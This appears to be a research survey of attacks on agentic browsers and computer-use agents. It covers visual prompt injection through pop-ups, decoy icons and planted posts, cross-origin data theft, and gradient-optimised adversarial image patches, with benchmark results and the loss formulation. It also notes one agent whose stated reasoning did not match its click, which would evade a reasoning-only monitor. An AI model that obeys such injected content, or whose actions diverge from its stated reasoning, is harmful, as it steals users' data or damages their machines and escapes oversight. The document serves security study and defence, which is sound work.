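# Attacks on agentic browsers and computer-use agents through adversarial screen content and zero-click code execution

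## How browser and computer-use agents see and act, and where an attacker gets in

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can read pages and act on sites where the user is already logged in. Examples include ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Gemini. A computer-use agent observes the whole screen, mainly through screenshots, and acts by mouse, keyboard or terminal. With either one, the user states a goal in ordinary language and the software works through the steps. *Agentic Browser Security*, a post by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser company Brave, contrasts an assistant that summarises what a page says about flights to London with an agent that can book one for next Friday, which means filling in forms and spending money.

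Browser and computer-use agents have to read pages, messages and images made by strangers, and an attacker can design that content to manipulate them. Text in a pop-up may lead an agent to click a harmful link, and slight changes to an image's pixels may have the same effect on some models. In the most serious cases, the attacker can run a program of their choice on the user's computer without the user clicking anything suspicious.

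### The agent loop

At the centre of such an agent is a vision-language model, which takes text and images as input and produces text. The model cannot press a key. Other software does that, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how the two work together. In outline:

1. The user states a task.
2. The application sends the model the task and an observation, such as a screenshot.
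3. The model outputs text that names an action, for instance a left click at a pair of pixel coordinates.
4. An action parser, which is ordinary code on the developer's side, turns that text into a click, keystroke or command.
5. The computer executes it.
6. The application captures a new observation and sends it back to the model.

The cycle repeats, usually without further input from the user, until the model answers in plain text or the program reaches its step limit.

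Unless the developer adds checks, the action parser carries out any well-formed action it receives, with all the permissions of the account it runs under. Anthropic's current version also lets the model return several actions at once, such as a click, a typed string and another click. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve important actions to ask before each one, because a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn.

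*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on real operating systems inside virtual machines, models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the computer is in a state *s*. The agent receives an observation *o* and outputs an action *a*, and the computer moves to a new state *s′ = T(s, a)*, from which the next observation comes. Partial observability matters for security because the observation leaves out most of the state, including where a link leads and what other programs are running. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 910 tasks that require visual understanding of self-hosted shopping, classifieds and forum sites, uses the same model.

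The screenshot can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) points out that these agents plan from a still image and then act on a live screen. If the page loads a new element in between, the click can land on a different button from the one the agent chose.

### What the model receives

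Agents differ in what they observe. A screenshot shows the rendered text, pictures and layout that a person would see, but not the address behind a button. The page's code, which the browser organises into a tree of elements called the DOM, contains such addresses, along with material that never appears on screen. The accessibility tree, made for tools such as screen readers, is a simplified description of the interface that lists elements with their roles and names. Even so, the raw trees in OSWorld run to millions of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, so Xie and colleagues keep only each element's tag, name, text, position and size.

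A fourth option is a numbered list of the page elements an agent can click or type into. In a version called Set-of-Marks, software draws a numbered box around each of these elements on the screenshot, and the model answers with a number. Koh and colleagues chose this version partly because many models at the time were poor at giving exact coordinates. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model a similar list of references, and the model falls back on coordinates for content that the tree does not describe, such as an interface drawn as a single image.

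A screenshot-only agent has to find a button visually and output its position. A browser-use agent works in a browser and receives a list of page elements along with the screenshot, so it can select item 14 from the list instead. The list makes clicking more reliable, but it also gives an attacker another place to insert text, such as an element's hidden label, which can reach the agent without appearing on the screen. A screenshot-only agent never receives that label, though it is still exposed to anything the page displays.

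*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides an example that covers the whole loop. The user asks for the lowest price of a 55-inch television on Walmart. The researchers built a local imitation of the shop's homepage and covered it with a box stating that the session has expired and asking the user to sign in again. The application takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model outputs a click on the sign-in button, the parser converts this into a mouse event, and the browser follows the button's link to a page that the attacker controls. The next screenshot shows username and password fields, and the model outputs text to type into them.

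The first screenshot did not show the attacker's address, which appeared only in the page's HTML. The element list used by the browser-use agent in this study also omitted link destinations, giving only each item's index, role and label. The request to sign in was plausible, because shops do log people out and signing in again is a reasonable step towards finding a price. The browser had the link's address before following it, so a check at the point of execution could have used information that the model lacked.

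### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the record of earlier steps and the newest observation as one long sequence, and produces a continuation. A database can accept a command and a customer's text separately, so that the text never runs as a command, but there is no equivalent guarantee that a language model won't follow instructions in the text it is given to read.

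*Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) quotes the central finding of a Brave post of the same name. In August 2025, when a user asked Comet for a summary, it passed part of the page to its model "without distinguishing between the user's instructions and untrusted content". Labels can help the model tell them apart. Anthropic's interface returns each screenshot in a block marked as a tool's output, although the block is inside a message with the role "user". But the model must still give the label the right weight, which depends on training. Anthropic says that it has trained Claude to resist instructions in page content and that it runs classifiers over what the tools return. Its documentation still warns that Claude sometimes follows such instructions even when they conflict with the developer's, and Anthropic tells developers that "everything a page supplies is untrusted input".

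In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. When the instructions reach the agent through what the screen displays, researchers call this visual prompt injection. Jones and colleagues describe it as working "through the pixels", so a filter that cleans only a page's text or code can miss it. The "session expired" box is also an injection, even though it contains nothing that reads like an order to an AI system.

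### What an attacker controls and knows

An attacker who owns a whole site has the strongest position, controlling everything on the page, including its layout, its timing and what happens after a click, but must first get the agent to visit. Most attackers control less. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the owner of a page from a user who can only post on it, such as a Reddit commenter. The commenter controls a few lines of text, but on a site the victim already trusts and visits. An advertiser rents space on someone else's page and chooses where the ad links. Someone who uploads a product photograph controls that image. An email or calendar invite delivers the attacker's text into the user's own account without any visit to a hostile page. Attackers could use a calendar invite to exploit PleaseFix, a set of flaws that security researchers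 disclosed in agentic browsers.

An attacker in the same position can present content in different ways. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes four in its test environment: instructions inside ordinary posts or messages, a pop-up that blocks the page, a notice or banner beside the task, and a promoted advertisement. Beyond web pages, Jones and colleagues also consider linked files and the output of other tools, such as error messages. They assume an attacker who can write to all of these but cannot tamper with the agent's platform or model.

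Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. A black-box attacker has neither, but may still know a lot. Wang and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who can query the agent at will and read its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues assume one who also knows how the defence works and can try up to ten versions of a page against it. Someone who posts a single comment without testing the attack is a black-box attacker too, and success rates for better-informed attackers are a poor guide to what this person would achieve.

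### Three routes to harm

Readable content influences the model through its meaning. The attacker writes something that makes a harmful action look like part of the task, or more urgent than the task. The attacker needs no special computation to do this. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) found in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that agents clicked pop-ups that people would typically recognise and ignore.

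In the usual white-box method for making an adversarial image, the attacker picks the output the model should produce, uses the gradients to find small pixel changes that make that output more likely, and repeats the adjustment many times. The finished image need not contain any readable instruction, so a person looking at it may not notice anything wrong. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) presents one such method, WebMirage, which alters part of a page so that the agent selects the attacker's item over the best match. WebMirage optimises for the command that the browser finally executes, because the attack fails if the parser cannot turn the model's output into the right click.

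The remaining route is an ordinary software bug in the browser, an extension, the action parser, or a helper program the agent relies on. Helper programs often communicate over localhost, the address that programs on the same machine use to reach each other. They frequently require no password because the developer assumed only trusted local software would connect. If a hostile page can get a request through to one of these programs, it may not matter how well the model resists manipulation.

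The most serious outcome is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on the victim's machine. Conventionally, the attacker injects code directly or reaches a privileged interface. Jones and colleagues add a version specific to agents, in which the attacker leads the agent through a series of steps, such as downloading a file and saving it to disk, that each look harmless but together run the attacker's code. Remote code execution can therefore come from persuasion, a bug, or one followed by the other. The repair depends on the cause. A developer can patch a bug such as a faulty password check and test that the hole is closed. Training a model against persuasion lowers an attack's odds of success, but the size of the reduction has to be measured again for each new attack.

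In phone security, "zero-click" usually describes an attack that succeeds as soon as a message arrives, before the owner has touched anything. For agents, it means that the victim does nothing beyond ordinary use, which nearly always includes a request. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) demonstrates an attack in which the user opens the attacker's page and asks for a summary, and the agent carries out the remaining steps. In the television example, the user never clicks the sign-in button, but someone did ask the agent to shop. A poisoned calendar invite comes closer to the stricter meaning, because the user need not visit anything hostile and only has to ask about the week's appointments, or not even that if the agent checks the calendar on a schedule.

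### The same-origin policy

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one origin from reading a page that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. All three must match, so the http and https versions of the same address count as two origins. If a bank is open in one tab and a hostile site in the next, the hostile site's script cannot read the balance. The policy does not stop a person from copying the balance out of one tab and pasting it into the other, because that person has chosen to move it.

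An agent runs automatically, like a script, but it reads and types much as the user would and keeps a history of what it has read. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which a user has the agent handle payment details on one site and then sends it to another, where an attacker has left instructions to write those details into the page. This achieves what a forbidden script would have done, but the browser's check doesn't block it because no script crosses an origin. Data can also leak without an attacker, for instance when a page contains an embedded frame from another site and the agent, asked to summarise the page into a text box, includes the frame's contents.

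Where an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) goes slightly too far in concluding that injection makes the policy "irrelevant" because the assistant acts with the user's logged-in privileges. The policy still restricts scripts. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They carried out a full data theft on ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for one if an injection succeeded. The theft also required the sensitive site to have permissive cookie settings and allow other pages to embed it, and many sites with something to protect will not meet those conditions. However, data theft can also work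 in the opposite direction, with an embedded advertisement taking data from the page around it. Brave, Edge and Firefox had the stronger protection at the time, but their agents could do less.

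## Controlled tests of pop-ups and decoy buttons

Pop-ups are easy to study because researchers can add one to an existing test environment and tell from the position of the agent's next click whether it clicked the pop-up. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured how often five vision-language models clicked pop-ups designed to target them. Later researchers have changed the pop-up, replaced it with a decoy icon, or tracked what happens after the first click to see whether any damage results.

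### A pop-up written for an agent

The pop-up in the 2024 study has up to four parts:

- The attention hook is a short phrase that makes the pop-up look relevant. By default, a language model writes it by condensing the user's own request.
- The instruction names the place to click, either as exact coordinates or as the pop-up's number in the agent's list of elements.
- The information banner imitates a confirmation button.
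- The accessibility description repeats the hook and the instruction as text, for agents that read the accessibility tree.

This default version assumes the attacker knows what the user asked for, where the pop-up will appear and how the agent numbers the items on the page. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the attacker's ideal case, then remove these advantages one at a time. They suggest such a pop-up could reach a screen through a malicious advertisement, a script injected into a vulnerable site, or a clickable image in a phishing email.

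The tests used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena. The OSWorld tests included both screenshot-only agents and agents that also receive numbered elements, while the VisualWebArena tests included only the second kind. Software inserted a pop-up at every step where the screen had room for one. If the agent clicked the pop-up, the environment discarded the click.

Each cell in the table below shows how often the agent clicked a pop-up, as a share of the steps that showed one. The brackets give the percentage of tasks the agent completed, first without pop-ups and then with them.

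| Model | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, numbered elements | VisualWebArena, numbered elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.3% (18 → 2) | 91.8% (52 → 8) | 78.0% (50 → 43) |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% (8 → 6) | 91.2% (6 → 2) | 62.1% (64 → 46) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0% (6 → 4) | 88.7% (18 → 6) | 70.1% (49 → 44) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 100% (22 → 0) | 95.3% (44 → 6) | 78.4% (54 → 47) |
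| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.0% (22 → 4) | 94.8% (58 → 10) | 76.8% (50 → 49) |

The study's headline figures average different columns of this table. The 86% attack success rate is the mean of all three columns. The share of actions on OSWorld that were pop-up clicks, 92.7%, is the mean of the two OSWorld columns, and the corresponding 73.1% is the mean of the VisualWebArena column. The 47% fall in task success is relative, as mean completion fell from 34.7% to 18.5%, or about 16 percentage points.

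Most of that fall happened on OSWorld. On VisualWebArena, mean completion dropped only from 53.3% to 45.8%, even though the agents clicked pop-ups at nearly three-quarters of the steps that showed one. More than half of its tasks take five steps or fewer and the limit was 30, so an agent could waste many clicks and still finish. OSWorld tasks needed more exploration and had a limit of 15 steps.

A click led nowhere, so the drop in completed tasks mostly reflects wasted time. Zhang and colleagues argue that this understates the danger, since a real click could open a hostile site or download malware. That is plausible, but their test could not check it because no hostile page followed the click. Some baselines are also very low. Without an attack, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed three of the 50 OSWorld tasks from screenshots, so its fall from 6% to 4% is a single task. All five models date from 2024,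 and their click rates can't be used to predict a current model's.

### Which part of the pop-up does the work

Zhang and colleagues then varied one part of the pop-up at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. When they removed all the text, the click rate fell to 2.4% for the screenshot-only agent, 3.7% for the OSWorld agent with numbered elements, and zero on VisualWebArena. The agents were therefore responding to the words rather than clicking any box that appeared. Halving the pop-up's size made little difference, with click rates of 87.4%, 90.1% and 60.0%, in the same order.

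Knowing the user's request helped the attacker a great deal against some agents and less against others. When a generic virus warning replaced the request, the screenshot-only agent still clicked 90.0% of the time. The rate fell to 58.3% for the OSWorld agent with numbered elements, and from 62.1% to 1.1% on VisualWebArena. The study attributes these drops to the fact that agents with numbered elements also received the warning as text, which safety training may have made them less likely to act on. When a language model had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the three rates were, in the same order, 53.9%, 34.4% and 8.0%. These rates are more relevant to an advertiser, who can see what kind of page the advertisement will appear on but not what the user has asked for.

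The attacker has little need to know the pop-up's position when the agent works from a numbered list of screen elements. When the pop-up asked for a click without saying where, agents with such a list still clicked at 72.8% of steps on OSWorld and 58.4% on VisualWebArena, because the list already included the pop-up. The screenshot-only agent had to find the position visually, and its rate dropped from 93.3% to 11.3%. The paper concludes more broadly that the attacker has little need to know the position, but its results support this only for agents with numbered elements.

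Replacing the fake confirmation button with an accurate advertisement notice had surprisingly little effect, leaving every rate above 55%. Removing the text description lowered the rate from 91.8% to 68.1% on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 42.9% on VisualWebArena, so the agents with numbered elements were using both the picture and the text.

The models also wrote down their reasoning before each action, and Zhang and colleagues read 50 examples of successful attacks for each kind of OSWorld agent. In about nine cases out of ten, the reasoning included the coordinates or number from the pop-up's instruction, but in some cases it included nothing from the pop-up. One agent looking up flights on an airline's site wrote that it would click the field for the departure city. It then output the pop-up's coordinates instead, so a monitor that read only the stated reasoning would have found nothing wrong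 with that step.

The attack tended to fail when the agent treated the task as finished, when the answer to the user's question was visible on the page, or when the user had named a familiar tool such as the terminal. A system prompt instruction to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. A more specific warning cut the attack success rate to 52.0% for the screenshot-only agent, but the rate for the VisualWebArena agent was still 60.2%.

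### Pop-ups that the agent can reject

An agent might click a pop-up just to dismiss it, not because it trusts it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this ambiguity by giving the agent two options, one that trusts the pop-up and one that rejects it. The attack succeeds if the agent chooses trust. The paper's benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request is always harmless, and 50 of them involve pop-ups. A language model reasons about the current task and writes misleading pop-up text to suit it.

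Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 94% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in 44%. Six open-source agents ranged from 92% to 100%. The difference between two Claude models of the same generation shows that a high rate is not inevitable even when the text fits the task. Dividing the work between several models did not help much. When Sonnet 4.5 operated the interface and another model or a second copy of Sonnet did the planning, the rates ranged from 86% to 94%.

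Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted the attack as successful if any run went wrong. Opus 4.5 failed at least once on 22 of 50 tasks, which means between 22 and 66 failures over 150 runs, or a per-run rate between 14.7% and 44%. The 44% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can target the same user repeatedly, but the rate for a single encounter could be much lower.

### Decoys that give no instruction

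The pop-ups described so far all use persuasive text. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead added ordinary icons to a screenshot, close to the button the agent was supposed to click. The icons contain no commands for a filter to detect, and the method needs no access to the target model's gradients.

The test set contains 885 screenshots, each with a one-step instruction and a known correct target. For each screenshot, a vision-language model proposes an icon and a place to put it. Software then retrieves a matching icon from a large collection from real interfaces and pastes it in. To keep the test fair, the icon may not cover a significant part of the target or be a near-copy of it. The search runs for up to five rounds, with three alternatives in each. The most promising image from each round goes forward to the next, so icons accumulate on the screen.

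Yang and colleagues measured how often a model's click missed its target and how often it landed on an added icon. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust of the nine models in the main comparison, missed 22.2% of the time and clicked an added icon 15.3% of the time, with icons that the researchers had tuned against a different, open model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model trained to operate interfaces, missed on 33.0% of the screenshots and clicked an added icon on 23.7%. With randomly placed icons, Sonnet 4.6 missed only about 3.2% of the time. Random icons also attracted almost no clicks, so the choice of icon and its position explain the effect better than clutter does.

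The 22.2% rate counts a screenshot if any of up to 15 edited versions caused a miss. After a single round of three versions, the rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 7.0%. The attacker also needs to know the current instruction and the location of the right button, and must be able to draw beside it. An advertiser usually cannot put an icon next to a mail program's send button. Each trial ends with one predicted click on a still image, so the trials do not test whether an agent would notice the mistake on its next screenshot and go back.

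*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against nine common disturbances that involve no attacker, including pop-up windows, a changed screen resolution, accidental clicks, a lost network connection and a login request. Applying these to OSWorld's tasks produced 3,321 test tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.2% of tasks under normal conditions, 10.3% with pop-ups, 11.7% with a changed resolution and about 18.1% on average across the nine disturbances. Agents sometimes clicked on a pop-up even though the button they needed was in full view.

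The general-purpose models in this benchmark completed so few tasks even without pop-ups that their losses are hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 4.2% to 1.4% with pop-ups, or from roughly 16 tasks to five. The UI-TARS result is more informative because it shows that a harmless window can more than halve the number of completed tasks. A drop in task success under attack is therefore weak evidence that the agent obeyed the attacker. To establish that, researchers have to record where the agent clicked or what it did next.

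### From a click to a completed harm

An agent can cause some harms with a single click, such as approving a request for access, but others take several steps. To steal a document, for example, the agent has to find it, open it, copy the contents and send them somewhere. Three benchmarks from 2025 score both whether the agent starts the attacker's task and whether it finishes.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases on interactive imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The attack is a pop-up advertisement on the first three sites and a message or an email on the other two. The attacker does not know the user's request or the agent's design, and asks the agent to do something with real consequences, such as finding a file of bank details on the computer (a mock file in the tests) and using it to fill in a form.

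Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. The majority vote matched human labels for 98% of attempts and 95% of completions. The table gives the attempt rate, then the completion rate, for some of the agents, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
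|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4% | 17.8 / 12.2% | 1.1 / 0% | 53.9 / 51.3% | 46.2 / 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7% | 59.4 / 36.7% | 19.4 / 16.7% | 59.0 / 46.2% | 38.5 / 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100 / 100% | 100 / 98.3% | 100 / 96.5% | 23.3 / 16.7% | 41.7 / 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser use | 100 / 96.5% | 100 / 84.2% | 94.7 / 84.2% | 86.7 / 73.3% | 56.7 / 46.7% |
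| GPT-5, browser use | 100 / 96.5% | 100 / 84.2% | 100 / 96.5% | 80.0 / 76.7% | 56.7 / 50.0% |

Once diverted, the browser-use agents often went on to do damage. GPT-5 attempted the malicious task in all pop-up cases and finished it in 84% to 97% of them. These results answer one doubt about the 2024 study, that agents might click a pop-up and then do nothing harmful.

On the Amazon pages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 31.7% of the malicious tasks as a computer-use agent and 100% as a browser-use agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the defences in Anthropic's computer-use system. Those defences may well have helped, but the computer-use agents worked with local files and commands while the browser-use agents worked with a Google Drive account, so part of the gap may come from task difficulty. The comparison between the two Claude versions as computer-use agents is cleaner.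 The newer model was more vulnerable on the three pop-up sites, and on Booking.com it recognised the attack and declined in 16.7% of cases, compared with 64.4% for the older one.

How well the attack fits the user's request also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task 96.7% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.7% of the time when the user asked for a summary. The 56.7% in the table is the average of these two rates. Cao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the low computer-use rates on the BBC pages, where the user wanted a news summary and a pop-up looked out of place. Poor fit cannot fully explain those low rates, because the browser-use agents in the table attempted the malicious task on the BBC pages at least 94.7% of the time.

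Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, object to tests that let the attacker create pop-ups. An attacker who controls the forms on a shop's checkout page, for example, can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. In their benchmark, the attacker can only post as an ordinary user, writing issues or comments on a copy of the software-development site GitLab, or posts or comments on a copy of Reddit. They combine 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the email address on an account, with two user requests and two ways of writing the injection, for 84 cases. A language model judges whether the agent left the user's task, and fixed rules check whether the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

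Agents left the user's task far more often than they completed the attacker's goal. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the highest rates, leaving the user's task in 85.7% of cases and completing the attacker's goal in 16.7%. The figures were 53.6% and 3.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 42.9% and 3.6% for GPT-4o with screenshots and numbered elements. The researchers traced GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that nearly half of the runs began with a step towards the attacker's goal, but the agent then often clicked on unrelated items or returned to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence" and warn that it will protect less as agents improve.

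*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for that warning, using a framework that joins imitation websites to a full Ubuntu desktop. Here too, the attacker can only post text where users normally can, in a forum, a chat or a shared file. The 864 cases pair everyday requests, such as installing software using an online guide, with harms to the user's machine, including deleted files, stopped services and stolen documents. Scripts check the machine afterwards, and a case counts as a completed harm only if they find the damage. A language model separately judges whether the agent attempted the harm.

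In the main experiment, the researchers placed each agent directly on the poisoned page and ran each case three times, counting the case as a success if any run succeeded. GPT-4o attempted the harm in 92.5% of cases and completed it in 66.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it in 64.4% and completed it in 42.9%. Agents often managed to delete a file, which takes one command, but none managed to steal data through the forum or the shared-file service, which takes several steps. Most agents still attempted the theft in around half of the cases or more.

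Supervision also affected how often attacks succeeded. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in 2025, asks the user to confirm important actions and pauses when it suspects an injection. With those checks, 7.6% of attacks succeeded, but that figure depends on a user who is watching and decides correctly each time. When the researchers simulated an inattentive user who approves everything, the rate was 30.9%.

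Liao and colleagues also tested newer models from the beginning of the task, so the agent had to reach the poisoned page by itself. They chose the 50 cases that had worked best against the earlier agents, which makes the rates higher than a random selection would give. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the harmful action in 50% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 50%.

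Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 both carried out the harm in 50% of cases, but the attacks on them failed for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the right page in 15 cases, ignored the injection in three, and tried to follow it but could not finish in seven. The older model's limited ability therefore protected users in 22 cases. Opus 4.6 identified the injection as an attack in 25 cases and carried out the harm in the other 25. It never failed to reach the page or to finish, so the result depended entirely on whether it recognised the attack.

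### Why the rates do not form a ranking

In three of these tests, measures of how well attacks worked on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 6% to 96%. The model clicked pop-ups at 96.0% of steps in the screenshot-only OSWorld test. In WASP, it left the user's task in 58.3% of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 6.0%. In RedTeamCUA, its computer-use version attempted the harmful action in 74.4% of cases and completed it in 31.2%.

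| Test | What counts as success for the attacker | What the rate is a share of | How the researchers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A click on the pop-up | Steps that show a pop-up | Position of the click |
| Ding and colleagues, pop-up tasks | Choosing to trust the pop-up | Tasks, if any of three runs succeeds | Position of the click |
| Yang and colleagues | A missed target or, more strictly, a click on a decoy | Screenshots, if any of up to 15 versions succeeds | Position of the click |
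| Sun and colleagues | No attacker; the measure is the user's task | Tasks completed | Final state of the computer |
| Cao and colleagues | An attempted or completed malicious task | Cases, averaged over three runs | Vote of three language models |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Leaving the user's task, or reaching the attacker's goal | 84 cases | Language model for the first, fixed rules for the second |
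| Liao and colleagues | An attempted or completed harm | Cases, with success in any of three runs enough | Language model for attempts, scripts for harm |

When a single click is enough to cause harm, the rate per task is the relevant measure, and it can differ widely from the rate per step even in the same experiment. In one variation of the 2024 study, the researchers repeated a warning to the agent at every step and slightly reworded the pop-up. GPT-4 Turbo then clicked at only 10.4% of steps, but it clicked at least once in 44% of tasks. If an agent clicks with independent probability *p* at each of *n* steps, the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 81% for *p* = 0.104 and *n* = 15. The observed 44% is lower, which suggests that the clicks were concentrated in certain tasks or that many tasks showed the pop-up fewer than 15 times.

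Ding and colleagues ran the same six agents on two benchmarks and found that attacks succeeded 1.9 times as often on OS-Blind as on VPI-Bench. They conclude that OS-Blind, their own benchmark, is harder and more realistic. That may be true, but using the same agents doesn't control for differences between the benchmarks. OS-Blind also includes phishing sites, illegal content and tasks that are harmful in themselves, and the higher rate could equally reflect harms that take less work to complete.

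Comparisons within one test are more reliable because the criterion and the attacker stay the same. These include the blank pop-up versus the one with text, Opus 4.5 versus Sonnet 4.5, and a reply versus a summary.

### What planted attacks leave unknown about real sites

The chance that a user comes to harm during a task can be written as a product:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(diverted | exposure) × P(completed | diverted)

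The attack benchmarks measure the second factor, the third, or both. They place the attack where the agent will encounter it, which sets the first factor close to one, so they don't measure how often an agent would encounter such content on the open web. Zhang and colleagues added a pop-up at every step that had room for one, and most of the RedTeamCUA tests begin on the page that contains the attack.

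The pop-up advertisements in VPI-Bench were part of pages that the researchers built and hosted themselves. A real advertisement would have to pass an advertising network's review, appear on a page the agent visits and avoid any pop-up blocker in the browser. It might also be confined to a small fixed space and labelled as an advertisement. The 2024 results suggest that size and labelling would not protect an agent much. Review and blocking might, but the experiments did not include them.

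Imitation sites also lack a real site's fraud checks and second password prompt, and they run at the researchers' address with invented accounts. An agent might be more suspicious there than on the real Amazon, or less careful because it has guessed that nothing is at stake. The agents tested are often research frameworks or developer interfaces, which lack some of a finished product's protections. Operator's results show that a confirmation step can change the rate by a factor of four.

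The attacks in these tests were also weaker than they could have been. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make their wording more persuasive or optimise it automatically. The WASP injections were written by hand, and some were implausible, such as one that told the agent to delete a whole project in order to comment on it. A real attacker could revise a page until it worked, and if the page reached enough agents, only a small share of visits would need to succeed.

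## Images optimised to steer an agent

In the pop-up tests, the attacker wrote text to steer the agent. An attacker with white-box access to the agent's model can instead compute an adversarial image, which may look like an ordinary wallpaper or product photograph. Researchers call the image a patch when it fills only part of the screen.

Researchers have used optimised images to make agents run terminal commands, open websites and choose one product over another. Many reported success rates are above 90%, but some measure what the model wrote and others measure what the browser or computer then did. The gap between the two can be large.

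### How the pixels are computed

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The attacker picks the text they want, called the target string, and measures how unlikely the model is to write it when given a particular screenshot:

L(x, p, y) = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, p, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here *x* is the screenshot, *p* is the text the model receives, including the user's request, and *yⱼ* is the *j*th token of the target string *y*. *P* is the probability of that token, given the screenshot, the text and the earlier tokens of the string. The loss, *L*, is zero if the model is certain to write the string and rises as the string becomes less likely.

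Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower a loss like this one. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The gradient shows whether a little more red, green or blue in each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. This method, projected gradient descent, comes from earlier research on fooling image classifiers.

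An image that works on only one screenshot is of little use, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or what else will be on the screen. The attacker therefore lowers the total loss over many screenshots and requests at once. In notation adapted from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack: Visual Patch Attacks*, the problem is:

minimise over δ: Σₓ Σₚ L(x ⊕ δ, p, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

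- δ is the perturbation, meaning the amounts added to the pixels' colour values.
- x ⊕ δ is the screenshot after adding the perturbation, but only in the region the attacker controls.
- Σₓ and Σₚ add up the loss over all the training screenshots and all the training requests.
- ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value.
- ε is the limit on that change.

A tighter limit on how much each colour value (0 to 255) can change makes the alteration harder to notice but the attack less effective. WebMirage, an item-selection attack, succeeded on 73.2% of shopping tasks with a limit of 8, 93.8% with a limit of 16, and 98.9% with a limit of 32.

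### Why the attacker aims for a string of text

The attacker's end goal is usually to change something on the computer, for example by copying a file. Liu and colleagues write this as maximising Pr[G(E) = 1], where *E* is the machine's final state and *G* returns 1 if the harm has happened. But the attacker can't compute a gradient for this goal, because the steps between the model's text and the machine's state do not respond smoothly to small changes.

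An action parser might search the model's text for the word "click" followed by two numbers. Because the text either matches that pattern or doesn't, making one pixel slightly redder almost always leaves the parser's result unchanged, so the slope is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the image. Similarly, a file on the operating system either exists or doesn't, and no formula connects its existence to the colour of a pixel. The attacker therefore chooses a string that the parser should accept and that should do the harm once executed, and optimises the image to make the model output it.

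An attack's success rate depends heavily on the string the image is optimised to produce. An agent's response often includes reasoning that the parser discards, and an image optimised for the whole response has to reproduce that reasoning too. WebMirage analysed each agent's code to find which parts of the response reach the browser, then optimised for those parts alone. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%, averaged over four agent configurations.

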